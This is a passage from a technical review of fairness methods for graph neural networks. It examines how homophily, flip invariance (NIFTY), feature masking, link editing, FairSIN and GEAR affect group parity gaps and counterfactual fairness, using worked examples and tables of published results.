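In one graph, men and women have very different features, with means of 1.5 and −1.5, but any two people are equally likely to be linked, and each person has about two links. Propagation brings the groups' features closer together, which fits the condition. For someone with a self-link and one neighbour from each group, the factor is (1/3) × √3 ≈ 0.58.

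In the other graph, both sexes have the same feature distribution. The men with the highest values form one tight community, the women with the lowest values form another, and everyone else forms a third. Propagation averages the high-scoring men's features with one another's and the low-scoring women's with one another's, so the two sexes' features then differ in a way that a check of the original columns would not detect.

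Something similar may happen in the Recidivism graph. Yang and colleagues count an average of 34.04 links per defendant, 15.79 of them to the other racial group, so h is about 0.54 and (2h − 1)√d is 0.42. At that value, averaging should narrow the gap, but Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, measured a ΔSP of 0.76 percentage points for an ordinary neural network that ignores links and 7.43 for a GCN. The links in this graph join defendants with similar records, so they are far from independent of the features.

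The condition fits the results better on Pokec-n, one of two samples from the Slovak social network, where the sensitive attribute is region. The average user has 16.53 links, of which only 0.73 lead to the other region, giving a factor of about 3.7. In *FMP*'s experiments, ΔSP rose from 1.53 points without links to 3.48 with a GCN. Qian and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 6.57 to 7.84. On a network of about 400 basketball players, they found that ΔSP fell from 4.00 without links to 2.03 with a GCN, even though 72% of links join players of the same nationality category.

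Homophily does not fully describe a graph's bias. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) tests this for link prediction models, using artificial graphs with adjustable structure. Fairness methods remained sensitive to other structural features when homophily stayed constant.

### Flipped records with no real counterpart

The same correlations make flipped records unrealistic. In a modified version of the loan example, each friend comes independently from the applicant's own group with probability 0.75. (This barely changes the earlier result, as ΔSP for the friends' average becomes 0.375.) One applicant in group 1 has 12 friends from group 1 and four from group 0. Flipping her attribute puts her in group 0 but leaves her friends unchanged, so only four of her 16 friends now share her group.

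The probability of any particular set of 12 and 4 is 0.75¹² × 0.25⁴ for a member of group 1 and 0.25¹² × 0.75⁴ for a member of group 0. The ratio is 3¹² / 3⁴ = 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. In a population of 10,000, about 1,130 members of group 1 would have exactly this mix of friends. The expected number in group 0 is 0.17, so probably nobody would be like the flipped applicant. Her own x of 0.25 hardly matters, since it favours group 1 by only 1.13 to 1.

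Flipping everyone's sensitive attribute at once restores a plausible mix of friends but leaves the features mismatched with the new attributes. For the applicant and her friends, the typical odds against the flipped version are about 8 to 1 with the single feature x, and more than a billion to one with ten independent features like it.

When a model trains on such records, the labels don't show the right prediction for a member of group 0 with 12 friends in group 1, so the similarity loss alone determines how the model behaves there. The model can also reduce that loss by moving weight from s to its proxies, which lowers accuracy on the real records only slightly if the proxies are good.

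In an extreme case, past decisions depended only on group membership and favoured group 1, so the label equals s. A linear regression on s, the applicant's x and the friends' average x then gives s a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. If flip invariance forces the weight on s to zero, the best fit gives the friends' average a weight of 0.76 and the applicant's own x a weight of 0.10. The difference between the groups' average scores falls from 1 to 0.24. Invariance removes most of the difference here because the proxies for s are weak. With ten independent features like x, each available for the applicant and as an average over friends, the difference between the groups' average scores would be 0.76.

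If the model has access to the friends' recorded attributes, it has a much better proxy for the applicant's own attribute, and flipping only the applicant's attribute leaves that proxy unchanged. For 98% of applicants, a rule that approves anyone with more than eight friends in group 1 makes the same decision as a rule that approves only members of group 1.

### Graphs with adjustable correlation

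To test methods under known conditions, Qian and colleagues built two artificial graphs, Syn-1 and Syn-2, each with 5,000 people. Each person has a group, a binary label and 48 features. Some features are noisy signals of the label and the rest are noisy signals of the group. The probability of a link between two people depends on both people's groups and labels, which gives ten probabilities in total. The researchers also edited the German credit, Recidivism and Credit graphs, adding or removing links of chosen types so that the links helped prediction.

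The table gives ΔSP in percentage points, then accuracy in per cent. FairGNN is one of the methods that train a GNN against an adversary.

| Graph | No links | GCN | NIFTY | FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 1.76 / 78.84 | 10.97 / 86.96 | 15.77 / 80.22 | 1.77 / 85.06 |
| Syn-2 | 10.52 / 71.04 | 22.04 / 78.98 | 31.87 / 73.06 | 1.17 / 74.74 |
| Edited German | 7.25 / 71.36 | 24.52 / 82.08 | 4.33 / 74.40 | 18.85 / 77.52 |
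| Edited Recidivism | 0.76 / 88.13 | 9.99 / 92.21 | 5.40 / 80.51 | 9.25 / 91.61 |
| Edited Credit | 2.26 / 76.91 | 16.86 / 82.61 | 6.85 / 75.73 | 6.76 / 79.02 |

Using the links improves accuracy and widens the gap on all five graphs. In Syn-1, the label is equally common in both groups, so a perfect predictor would have a ΔSP close to zero. The GCN's gap comes largely from uneven links. People with a negative label are linked to one another twice as densely in group 0 as in group 1, and the GCN classifies 95.4% of them correctly in group 0, compared with 78.9% in group 1. The extra errors in group 1 are false positives. In Syn-2, 56% of one group and 44% of the other have positive labels, so even perfect predictions would have a ΔSP of 12 points.

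NIFTY has a wider gap than the plain GCN on both artificial graphs. On Syn-1, its results vary so much between runs (a standard deviation of 6.1 points) that the difference could be due to chance, but on Syn-2 the increase from 22.04 to 31.87 is much larger than the variation. ΔEO also rises on Syn-2, from 24.09 to 31.47, so the groups' different label rates don't explain the increase.

We would expect this result if NIFTY shifted weight from s to its proxies, but it doesn't prove that NIFTY did so. The features of the artificial graphs are all noisy signals, with no separate entry for s, so the flip may have changed little. The results also don't separate the effect of the flip from the effects of NIFTY's noise and weight normalisation. On the edited graphs, where s is an ordinary column, NIFTY narrows the gap, but its accuracy is 7 to 12 points below the GCN's. On the edited Recidivism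 and Credit graphs, it is also less accurate than the network that ignores links.

FairGNN, which penalises any trace of the group in the representation, nearly eliminates the gap on the artificial graphs. It reduces the gap much less on the edited German and Recidivism datasets, so searching for leakage directly doesn't guarantee a small gap either.

### Masking features

Deleting the columns that stand in for the sensitive attribute, along with the attribute itself, requires knowing which columns they are. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the original table may not show this, because propagation changes the correlations. In the 16-friends example, x has a correlation of 0.24 with s, but the friends' average has a correlation of 0.45. In the German credit graph, they found a column that was almost unrelated to gender before propagation and strongly correlated with it afterward.

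The experiment compared two ways of choosing four columns to mask: ranking them by their original correlation with s, or by their correlation after propagation. With a GCN on German credit, ΔSP fell from 35.17 points without masking to 11.39 with the original ranking and 8.29 with the propagated one. AUROC fell from 74.11 to 73.78 and 72.75, respectively. On Credit, both rankings reduced ΔSP only from 12.86 to 12.00 and lowered AUROC by almost a point, evidently because the remaining nine columns accounted for most of the gap.

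Their method FairVGNN learns the mask instead. Each training round works as follows:

1. A generator assigns each column a probability of being kept and draws several random masks.
2. The GNN computes representations from the masked features and the unchanged links.
3. A discriminator tries to predict s from those representations, and the generator adjusts its probabilities to reduce the discriminator to guessing.
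4. The algorithm caps each first-layer weight in proportion to the probability of keeping the corresponding column, so the network can't rely heavily on columns that it usually masks.

The discriminator's input is the representations after propagation, so it can penalise a column that becomes informative about the sensitive attribute only through the links. But the method does not change the links.

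EDITS instead repairs the data before any GNN uses them. It adjusts features and links to reduce the distance between the groups' distributions, before and after propagation. The table shows how the two methods compared with an ordinary GCN in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' tests. Each cell gives ΔSP in points, then AUROC.

| Graph | Ordinary GCN | EDITS | FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.17 / 74.11 | 4.05 / 69.41 | 1.71 / 72.41 |
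| Credit | 12.86 / 73.87 | 10.90 / 73.01 | 5.02 / 71.34 |
| Recidivism | 7.35 / 87.08 | 6.64 / 86.44 | 6.53 / 85.68 |

FairVGNN has the smaller gap on all three graphs, but on two of them the model may be approving almost everyone. On German credit, its accuracy is 70.16% and its F1 is 82.14, while approving everyone would give 70% and 82.35. On Credit, its accuracy is 78.04% and its F1 is 87.08, while approving everyone would give roughly 77.9% and 87.6. The AUROC shows that the model still ranks applicants usefully, so a different approval threshold might bring back part of the gap. This explanation doesn't apply to Recidivism, where neither method removes more than about an eighth of the gap.

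### Changing the links

Link editing targets the averaging step. The table shows the results of several edits for the applicant with 12 friends in the same group and four outside it. The last column gives the standard deviation of the friends' average, because a noisier average is less useful for predicting repayment.

| Edit | Same group | Other group | ΔSP | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
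| None | 12 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Delete half of each | 6 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Delete four same-group links | 8 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Delete eight same-group links | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Triple the weight of cross-group links | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Add eight cross-group links | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

Deleting links without regard to group reduces the gap only by adding noise. Balanced deletion removes the gap but discards half of the applicant's friends. Adding links gives a less noisy average, but it connects her to people she doesn't know, whose finances may be unrelated to hers. No link edit affects a model's use of her own x, which alone gives a ΔSP of 0.20. Kariotakis and Konar object more generally that links carry information about both the task and the group, so correcting one disturbs the other.

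Reweighting also requires enough cross-group links. For the average user on Pokec-n, each cross-group link would need to count about 22 times as much as a same-group link. Wo and colleagues report that 46,134 of the 66,569 users have no cross-group links. Yang and colleagues tested reweighting as the simplest version of their method FairSIN. With a GCN on Pokec-n, it lowered ΔSP from 3.75 points to 2.56 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Wo and colleagues instead redirect same-group links to similar people in the other region, which raises the average number of cross-group neighbours from 0.73 to 8.13. Together with an adversarial discriminator, this reduced ΔSP to 0.67 and raised accuracy from 68.55% to 69.06%.

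FairSIN's other versions leave the links in place and add to the features. A small network learns to predict, from a person's own features, the average features of their neighbours in the other group. FairSIN multiplies this prediction by a weight and adds it to the person's features before message passing. In the example, people in group 1 have a mean x of 0.25 and their cross-group friends have a mean of −0.25, so adding the true average with a weight of 1 brings the group's mean to zero. The same happens in group 0, where the signs are reversed. A weight of 2 would produce a gap of the original size in the opposite direction, a form of leakage that Yang and colleagues warn about.

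The full method repeats this step in every layer and adds a discriminator. With a GCN, it cut ΔSP from 3.75 to 0.57 on Pokec-n and from 6.85 to 4.56 on Recidivism, with slightly higher accuracy on both. On Pokec-n, ΔSP was 2.22 without the discriminator and 2.51 without the added features, so the low figure depends on using both.

FairSIN's correction works poorly when a person's own features barely reveal their group, because the small network has no other input. If the features include s, for instance, the network can predict the cross-group average well. But if the only feature is a weak one like x, it hardly indicates which group to correct towards, and even the best possible prediction would shift the group means by only about 6% of what is needed. The friends' average would then still reveal the group.

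Kariotakis and Konar's own method, FairProp, avoids this by using everyone's group directly. After each round of averaging, it makes the smallest change to the representations that brings the group means together. They report the lowest parity gap among the methods they compared on node classification, and a gap of exactly zero when the model predicts a number instead of a class. That gap is zero because a linear prediction has equal group means whenever the representations do. However, equal mean scores do not guarantee equal approval rates when approval depends on a threshold. If both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 but standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, a lender that approves scores above 1 accepts 2% of the first group and 16% of the second.

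## Does flip invariance make outcomes more equal between groups?

Agarwal and colleagues report that NIFTY also narrows the gaps between groups, lowering ΔSP by 43.56% and ΔEO by 34.70% on average. They say this is because the training leaves less information about the sensitive attribute in the representations. Flip invariance alone doesn't guarantee smaller gaps, and the results vary widely between models.

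### What Proposition 1 proves

Proposition 1 in the NIFTY paper states that if the representations are counterfactually fair, then so is any classifier that uses only those representations. Under the paper's own definition this takes one line to prove: if a flip leaves z unchanged, it also leaves f(z) unchanged. But Agarwal and colleagues give a different proof, with a much stronger conclusion. It uses the mutual information I(s; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about s and is zero only if the two are independent. The proof takes counterfactually fair representations to be independent of the attribute, so that I(s; z) = 0. The classifier computes the label from z alone, which cannot add information about s, and therefore

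0 ≤ I(s; ŷ) ≤ I(s; z) = 0

The predicted label would then be independent of the group, and ΔSP would be zero apart from sampling error.

The first step is wrong because flip invariance compares two versions of one person's record, whereas independence compares people in group 0 with people in group 1. A flip-invariant representation can still differ between the groups if it uses features or links correlated with s.

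Suppose the groups are equal in size, 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in the north of a city, and z records only whether someone lives in the north. Flipping s never changes z, but I(s; z) is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. A lender that approves only people from the south has a ΔSP of 0.60. Kusner and colleagues noted in an appendix that a predictor using only features affected by the attribute need not satisfy statistical parity (a ΔSP of zero).

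NIFTY's results also contradict the stronger conclusion. On the Credit graph with JK, flipping the sensitive attribute changes the predicted label of only 0.02% of test nodes, yet ΔSP is 11.77 percentage points.

### The average and the individual cases

The table gives the gaps in percentage points, first without NIFTY and then with it.

| Graph | GNN | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 41.94 → 15.08 | 31.11 → 12.56 |
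| German | GIN | 14.85 → 4.39 | 8.28 → 2.82 |
| German | GraphSAGE | 23.79 → 6.10 | 15.13 → 6.34 |
| German | Infomax | 36.79 → 9.25 | 28.99 → 7.21 |
| German | JK | 20.12 → 4.98 | 9.75 → 3.42 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 8.49 → 3.16 | 5.93 → 2.99 |
| Recidivism | GIN | 9.91 → 6.57 | 6.83 → 5.17 |
| Recidivism | GraphSAGE | 1.82 → 6.43 | 2.16 → 5.23 |
| Recidivism | Infomax | 7.41 → 4.04 | 3.04 → 3.43 |
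| Recidivism | JK | 7.60 → 4.28 | 4.25 → 3.65 |
| Credit | GCN | 10.76 → 12.40 | 8.71 → 10.09 |
| Credit | GIN | 13.48 → 4.93 | 11.19 → 4.60 |
| Credit | GraphSAGE | 15.66 → 12.65 | 13.52 → 9.93 |
| Credit | Infomax | 14.57 → 11.83 | 12.26 → 9.52 |
| Credit | JK | 12.70 → 11.77 | 9.51 → 9.42 |

ΔSP falls in 13 of the 15 cases and ΔEO in 12. The published average reductions of 43.56% and 34.70% match the table exactly if every increase is counted as no change. Including the increases lowers them to 25.7% and 23.3%. Most of the difference between the two sets of averages comes from GraphSAGE on Recidivism, where a small starting value exaggerates the percentage change. Average ΔSP falls from 16.0 to 7.9 percentage points, but 80% of that reduction comes from German credit, the smallest of the three graphs.

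GraphSAGE on Recidivism is the clearest case of flip invariance improving while outcomes become less equal between groups. Its unfairness score falls from 6.39 to 0.46, while ΔSP more than triples. The standard deviations across runs are 1.51 before and 0.67 after, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. Two effects may have been partly cancelling out. If a model's use of other features raises group 1's approval rate by 7 points and its direct use of s lowers it by 5, the gap is 2 points. Removing the direct use leaves a gap of 7. Agarwal and colleagues do not test whether this happened.

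The increase for the GCN on Credit is much less certain. ΔSP rises from 10.76 to 12.40, but the standard deviations are 5.21 and 1.62, so the data are compatible with no change. Flipping age had changed only 2.04% of the ordinary GCN's labels, so there was little direct use of age for NIFTY to remove. Four of the five NIFTY models on this graph end up with a ΔSP between 11.77 and 12.65, regardless of their starting values. We would expect this if most of the gap comes through features other than the recorded age.

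### What could explain the gains

When the direct use of s favours the same group as the other features, removing that use should narrow the gap. This may explain part of the improvement for the GCN on German credit, where more than a fifth of the labels had depended on recorded gender. However, NIFTY also adds noise and normalises the weights, and either could narrow the gap without flipped records.

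The ablation on Recidivism supports this. Normalisation alone lowers the GCN's ΔSP from 8.49 to 5.86, about half the full method's reduction. The new loss alone lowers it to 4.29, but that loss may combine the flip with noise. RobustGCN, which uses no flips, has a ΔSP of 25.78 on German credit and 5.36 on Recidivism. On both datasets, its improvement over the ordinary GCN is about 60% of NIFTY's. On Credit, RobustGCN and NIFTY have almost identical gaps, 12.41 and 12.40.

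Regularisation can also narrow the gap by making predictions more uniform. Putting more weight on similar representations during training leaves less weight on separating good risks from bad ones, and a model that can't separate them does best by giving nearly everyone the majority label. If a lender approves 98% of applicants and the smaller group makes up 30% of them, the difference in approval rates (ΔSP) cannot exceed 0.02/0.30, or about 6.7 points, even if every rejected applicant belongs to that group.

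Results in *One Fits All* (2024) fit this pattern. On German credit, NIFTY reduced the GCN's ΔSP from 20.18 to 0.13 with age as the sensitive attribute, from 36.29 to 1.75 with gender, and from 34.13 to 1.19 with being single. AUROC fell from 65.90 to between 49 and 56, close to random guessing, while F1 rose from 77.32 to about 82, nearly the score from labeling every client a good risk. The GIN results on Credit in NIFTY's own experiments may have a similar cause, because AUROC also fell and F1 rose as the gap narrowed.

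Near-uniform predictions can't explain every gain. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared NIFTY with an ordinary GNN on seven graphs, and both gaps were smaller with NIFTY on all seven. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 14.7 to 2.42 while accuracy stayed at about 68%. On German credit, it fell from 32.4 to 0.26. The model must have rejected some clients there, because its accuracy was 64% and approving everyone would have given about 70%. The gains elsewhere were smaller or came with a greater loss of accuracy. On Recidivism, ΔSP fell only from 8.54 to 7.88. On Credit, it fell from 20.6 to 12.5, but accuracy dropped from 76.41% to 65.55%.

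A newer comparison, *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to NIFTY. Across its real-world datasets, the average ΔSP was 10.09 for NIFTY and 8.57 for a GCN, with standard deviations larger than either average. On Pokec-z, a second sample from the same social network as Pokec-n, the GCN had a ΔSP of 2.33 and NIFTY 3.45. Dong, Wang and colleagues had measured 10.4 for the GCN and 2.48 for NIFTY on that graph. NIFTY's ΔSP is similar in both tests, so whether it improves on the GCN depends mostly on the GCN's ΔSP.

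### Does a true counterfactual guarantee parity?

Flipping the sensitive attribute might fail to equalise outcomes only because it is a poor substitute for a true counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that full counterfactual fairness does amount to statistical parity, which they call demographic parity.

One of their two theorems states that counterfactual fairness implies parity. The proof assumes that the background factors u are independent of s and that the prediction depends only on u and s. Under counterfactual fairness, each person's prediction has the same distribution whichever value s takes. Averaging these distributions over a group gives the group's distribution of predictions, which is the same for both groups because u is distributed the same way in each. In the loan example, a rule that approves anyone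 whose income noise u₁ exceeds 2 approves the same share of each group.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts this for the special case but not in general. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, notes that a fair predictor may also use variables that precede the attribute, and these can differ between groups. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 grew up in a city. A lender that approves only people who grew up in a city is counterfactually fair but has a ΔSP of 0.60. Silva adds that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple relation to parity either.

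Where the assumptions hold, a gap between groups rules out counterfactual fairness, so violations can be detected without structural equations. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of graduate admissions in which sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables. Under that model, Berkeley's lower overall admission rate for women is enough to show a violation, even though the gap vanished within departments, because the full criterion counts an effect of sex on the choice of department as unfair.

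The proof does not apply to flip invariance. It relies on the fair predictor using only factors that are independent of s, whereas a flip-invariant predictor can use any feature. Rosenblatt and Witter tested one such predictor, a linear model of law school grades that omits race and sex. They compared its predictions across four groups defined by race and sex, using a statistic that grows as the groups' rankings diverge. The statistic was 829 for a model with all the features, 221 for the model without race and sex, and 0.35 for a model based on an inferred background variable. Omitting race and sex therefore reduced the differences between groups but did not eliminate them, since a value as high as 221 would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ if the groups did not differ.

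### Does parity guarantee counterfactual fairness?

Rosenblatt and Witter's other theorem goes in the opposite direction, from parity to flip invariance. The proof starts with any predictor that satisfies parity, sets the person's background factor u equal to its output, and defines a new predictor that returns u. Changing s in this model cannot change the prediction, because s doesn't affect u by construction.

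Silva objects that calling a score a background factor does not make it one, because a person's race may still have affected the score. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness for a causal model specified in advance, but say that their theorem concerns an analyst who can choose the model. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a causal model chosen for convenience can show that a decision is fair.

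Silva's counterexample uses a feature that is normally distributed in each group. A person's score is how many standard deviations they are above their own group's mean, so scores have the same distribution in both groups and parity holds at every threshold. The score a person would have had in the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between the values the feature would take for them in the two groups. Suppose an applicant scores 1 and the lender approves scores above 0.5. If ρ is 1, she would have scored 1 in the other group too. If ρ is 0.5, her score there would be 0.5 on average, and the lender would reject her half the time. Nobody can measure ρ, because each person is observed in only one group.

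Models such as x = 2s + u use the same noise in both worlds, which assumes that ρ is 1. Under this untestable assumption, linear predictors that satisfy parity are also counterfactually fair. They still may not be flip invariant. For example, x − 2s satisfies parity but changes when s is flipped while x stays fixed.

### When the two criteria agree

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, derive conditions under which counterfactual fairness matches a group measure. Which measure it matches depends on how the bias entered the data:

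- **Measurement error:** race affects whether police record a crime but not whether someone commits one. Counterfactual fairness then matches statistical parity.
- **Selection on the label:** both a disease and a patient's social position affect who gets a laboratory test, and the data cover only people who were tested. The matching measure is equalised odds, which requires equal rates of positive predictions among people with a positive label and also among those with a negative label.
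- **Selection on the features:** both finances and group membership affect who becomes a bank's client. The matching measure is calibration, which here means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups.

Anthis and Veitch tested this on census data with a simulated sensitive attribute. The table gives the gaps for a counterfactually fair predictor, in percentage points.

| Source of bias | Parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
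|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.05 | 9.06 | −81.58 |
| Selection on the label | 13.21 | −0.21 | 22.25 |
| Selection on the features | 14.28 | 7.89 | 0.40 |

A fair predictor can thus have a parity gap (ΔSP) of 13 or 14 points. If a lender's data cover only its own clients, the size of ΔSP may not show whether a predictor is counterfactually fair.

These results need three assumptions. The attribute must share no causes with the other variables. No two causal effects may cancel exactly, which excludes Silva's counterexample, where subtracting the group mean cancels the effect of group on the feature. The features that group affects must add no information about the label once group is known. This last assumption fails in the loan example if group affects income and income affects repayment.

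Under the same assumptions, one use of the flip produces counterfactual fairness. Anthis and Veitch train an ordinary model that uses s, run it on each record with s set to 0 and then to 1, and average the two predictions, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. The average is flip-invariant, like the predictions of a perfectly trained NIFTY model, but the invariance comes after training. During training the model can use s itself, so it doesn't have to rely on proxies. In the earlier extreme case, where the label equals s, the model puts all its weight on s and the averaged prediction is the same for everyone. Imposing invariance during training left a difference of 0.24 between the groups' average scores in that case.

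All of these results concern data in which no row affects another, and Silva notes that the original definition was not designed for predictions that combine information from several people. On a graph, even inferring parity from counterfactual fairness requires a further assumption. If an applicant's neighbours mostly belong to her group because of where her parents settled, changing her own attribute would not change who her neighbours are. A score based on their incomes could then be counterfactually fair to her and still favour one group.

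## Can a model generate more faithful counterfactuals?

GEAR, the method from Ma and colleagues, uses a trained generator to recompute a record's features and links, rather than only flipping its sensitive attribute. GEAR's predictions change much less between counterfactual graphs than NIFTY's do, but its ablations suggest that the generated records contribute little to this. More fundamentally, two generators can fit the same data equally well and still produce different counterfactuals for the same person.

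### How GEAR builds a counterfactual

GEAR assumes a causal diagram but no equations. In the diagram, nothing causes the sensitive attribute s, and s affects people's features, links and labels. Ma and colleagues leave out effects of features on links for simplicity, though they accept that such effects may exist.

The first step chooses the 20 people in each subgraph. Personalised PageRank computes a matrix of importance scores:

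R = α( I − (1 − α)Ā )⁻¹

Here Ā is the adjacency matrix with each column divided by its sum, and α is the probability that the random walk restarts. The inverse adds up walks of every length, weighting those of k steps by α(1 − α)ᵏ, so people with many short routes to the applicant score highest. The paper's formula lacks the inverse, presumably a misprint. As printed, it would give her friends negative scores and strangers a score of zero.

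The generator is a graph variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses each person in the subgraph into a vector h, and a decoder rebuilds everyone's features and links from these vectors and the values of s. Together they imitate abduction, action and prediction:

1. The encoder infers h for all 20 people. These vectors play the role of the noise u.
2. The developer changes one or more values of s.
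3. The decoder rebuilds the features and links from the same h and the new s.

To train the generator, GEAR minimises

L_r = E[ −log p(X, A | H, S) ] + KL[ q(H | X, A) ‖ p(H) ]

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the real subgraph. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between the encoder's distribution q and a fixed prior p(H), in which every entry of every vector is standard normal.

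This loss alone doesn't keep the sensitive attribute out of h. The earlier applicant in group 0 has an income of 34 and would have earned 44 in group 1. If h stored her income, the decoder could return 34 without using s, which is the same result the flip gives. If h stored nothing about her, the decoder's best estimate would be the group 1 average of 40. Only an h that records her noise of 4, and nothing about her group, leads to 44.

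GEAR therefore trains the encoder against an adversary that tries to predict group membership from the vectors. If this penalty is too strong, it causes the opposite error. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020), which develops a similar autoencoder for tabular data, notes that a loss term that encourages independence can make the model ignore the latent variables.

The adversary predicts the share of group 1 in the whole subgraph, sorted into four ranges. The applicant's own attribute changes that share by only 1/20. In a segregated network, her group predicts the share well, so the adversary would probably detect it. In a well-mixed network, h could retain her group with little penalty from the adversary, and the counterfactual would then resemble one made by flipping her attribute.

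### Training on the generated graphs

Ma and colleagues train the generator first, then use it to alter each subgraph in two ways. One copy flips the attribute of the person at the centre. Two more copies give the other 19 people random attributes and leave hers alone. The GNN computes a representation of her from each version, and the fairness loss is

L_f = average over i of [ (1 − λₛ) · D(zᵢ, zᵢ_own) + λₛ · D(zᵢ, zᵢ_nbr) ]

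where D is a distance such as the cosine distance, and λₛ is 0.4. The total loss adds 0.6 times L_f to the prediction loss, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The term zᵢ_nbr is an average over the two random draws, so errors can cancel. If one draw raises an entry of z by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.3, the average equals the original and the loss is zero, even though her neighbours' attributes affect her representation. Measuring the distance to each draw separately would prevent this.

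The loss also compares a real subgraph with versions rebuilt under changed values of the sensitive attribute s. Any reconstruction error makes these versions differ from the real subgraph, so training rewards a GNN for ignoring such errors as well as for ignoring s. A comparison with a copy rebuilt under the original values would separate the two effects.

A developer who trusts a particular causal model can substitute it for the autoencoder and keep the rest of GEAR unchanged.

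### Results

The table gives the counterfactual discrepancy δCF, then accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Ma and colleagues call the Recidivism graph Bail.

| Model | Synthetic | Recidivism | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.101 / 68.6 | 0.132 / 83.8 | 0.042 / 69.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.172 / 71.2 | 0.088 / 85.4 | 0.062 / 73.9 |
| FairGNN | 0.678 / 66.8 | 0.042 / 83.5 | 0.105 / 68.3 |
| NIFTY with GCN | 0.208 / 61.8 | 0.031 / 75.2 | 0.004 / 69.7 |
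| NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 0.147 / 66.4 | 0.013 / 82.3 | 0.004 / 75.1 |
| GEAR | 0.002 / 71.8 | 0.003 / 85.2 | 0.001 / 75.5 |

GEAR has the lowest δCF on all three graphs, and its accuracy roughly matches or exceeds that of the best ordinary GNN. On the synthetic graph, adding NIFTY to a GCN doubles δCF. This fits the earlier example in which flip training pushes a model away from x − 2s and towards x, though NIFTY's noise and normalisation may also contribute. FairGNN's δCF of 0.678 is stranger, because assigning labels by coin toss would change only half of them.

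GEAR does little to reduce the gaps between groups. Its ΔSP on the synthetic graph is 6.4 points, compared with 6.0 for the GCN. On Recidivism it is 5.8, compared with 3.6 for NIFTY with a GCN.

Only the synthetic graph has known counterfactuals. For the other two graphs, Ma and colleagues fitted a simple causal model to the data and scored every method against it, so those scores depend on how realistic the model is. They report generally consistent results with other causal models.

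### What the synthetic graph tests

Each of the 2,000 people in the synthetic graph has 50 hidden standard normal values, uᵢ. Ma and colleagues generate the rest from these:

xᵢ = (25 of the values in uᵢ) + sᵢ·v

P(Aᵢⱼ = 1) = σ( cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) + 0.01 if sᵢ = sⱼ )

yᵢ = 1 if w·uᵢ + 0.5·mᵢ is above average

Here σ is the logistic function, v and w are lists of random weights, and mᵢ is the share of group 1 among the person and their direct neighbours. The attribute shifts a typical feature by about one standard deviation, so a record with only the attribute flipped has badly wrong feature values.

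Group membership has only a small effect on links. The bonus for belonging to the same group is 0.01, while the cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Of the 4,120 links, 2,379 (58%) join members of the same group. With 40% of people in group 1, random linking would give 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A generator could therefore leave everyone's friends unchanged and still come close to the true counterfactual graph.

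The published link formula can't be the full procedure, because it would link about half of the two million possible pairs. If the code kept only the highest-scoring pairs, the bonus would have a larger effect, and a rough calculation puts about 58% of links within groups. The actual graph has a matching share, so it seems likely that the code includes a step like this.

The labels depend just as weakly on neighbours. If the weights in w are standard normal, w·uᵢ has a standard deviation of about 7, and the neighbour term can add at most 0.5. Switching all of a person's neighbours from group 0 to group 1 would change the person's label in about 3% of cases. A model that ignores other people's attributes therefore loses almost no accuracy on this graph, so GEAR's 71.8% is weaker evidence than it looks of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fair.

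### What the ablations remove

Ma and colleagues tested four reduced versions of GEAR. The table gives δCF.

| Version | Synthetic | Recidivism | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered subgraphs at all | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Without neighbour changes | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Without the person's own change | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Plain flips instead of generated subgraphs | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
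| Full GEAR | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The version in the first row never compares a person with any counterfactual, yet its δCF on the synthetic graph is 0.012, compared with 0.172 for GraphSAGE and 0.101 for the GCN. GEAR therefore has at least 90% of its advantage over either network on that graph before any fairness training. The share is about 72% on Recidivism and 56% on Credit when measured against GraphSAGE, which Ma and colleagues found to be the best encoder inside GEAR.

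Ma and colleagues do not explain this, but one possible reason is the use of small subgraphs. The counterfactual graphs that determine δCF contain newly drawn links, and a model that uses only 20 selected people may be less affected by those links than one that averages over every neighbour.

Changing the neighbours' attributes matters more than changing the person's own on every graph, even though the loss gives neighbour changes less weight. The δCF measure favours neighbour changes because computing it changes attributes throughout the graph.

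The version with plain flips tests the generator directly because it leaves out only the recomputed features and links. Replacing flips with generated subgraphs lowers δCF by 0.004, 0.004 and 0.003, or three to four people in every thousand. These differences exceed the variation between runs, so the generator probably helps, but only slightly. On the synthetic graph, the flipped records get most features wrong, yet training on them still lowers δCF to 0.006. GEAR's low scores are therefore little evidence of whether its generated records are accurate, and Ma and colleagues do not report comparing those records with the true counterfactuals.

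### Two models that fit the same data

Even a perfect fit to the data would not show that a generator is right. Suppose that income, in thousands, follows one of two equations:

Model A: income = 30 + 10·s + u

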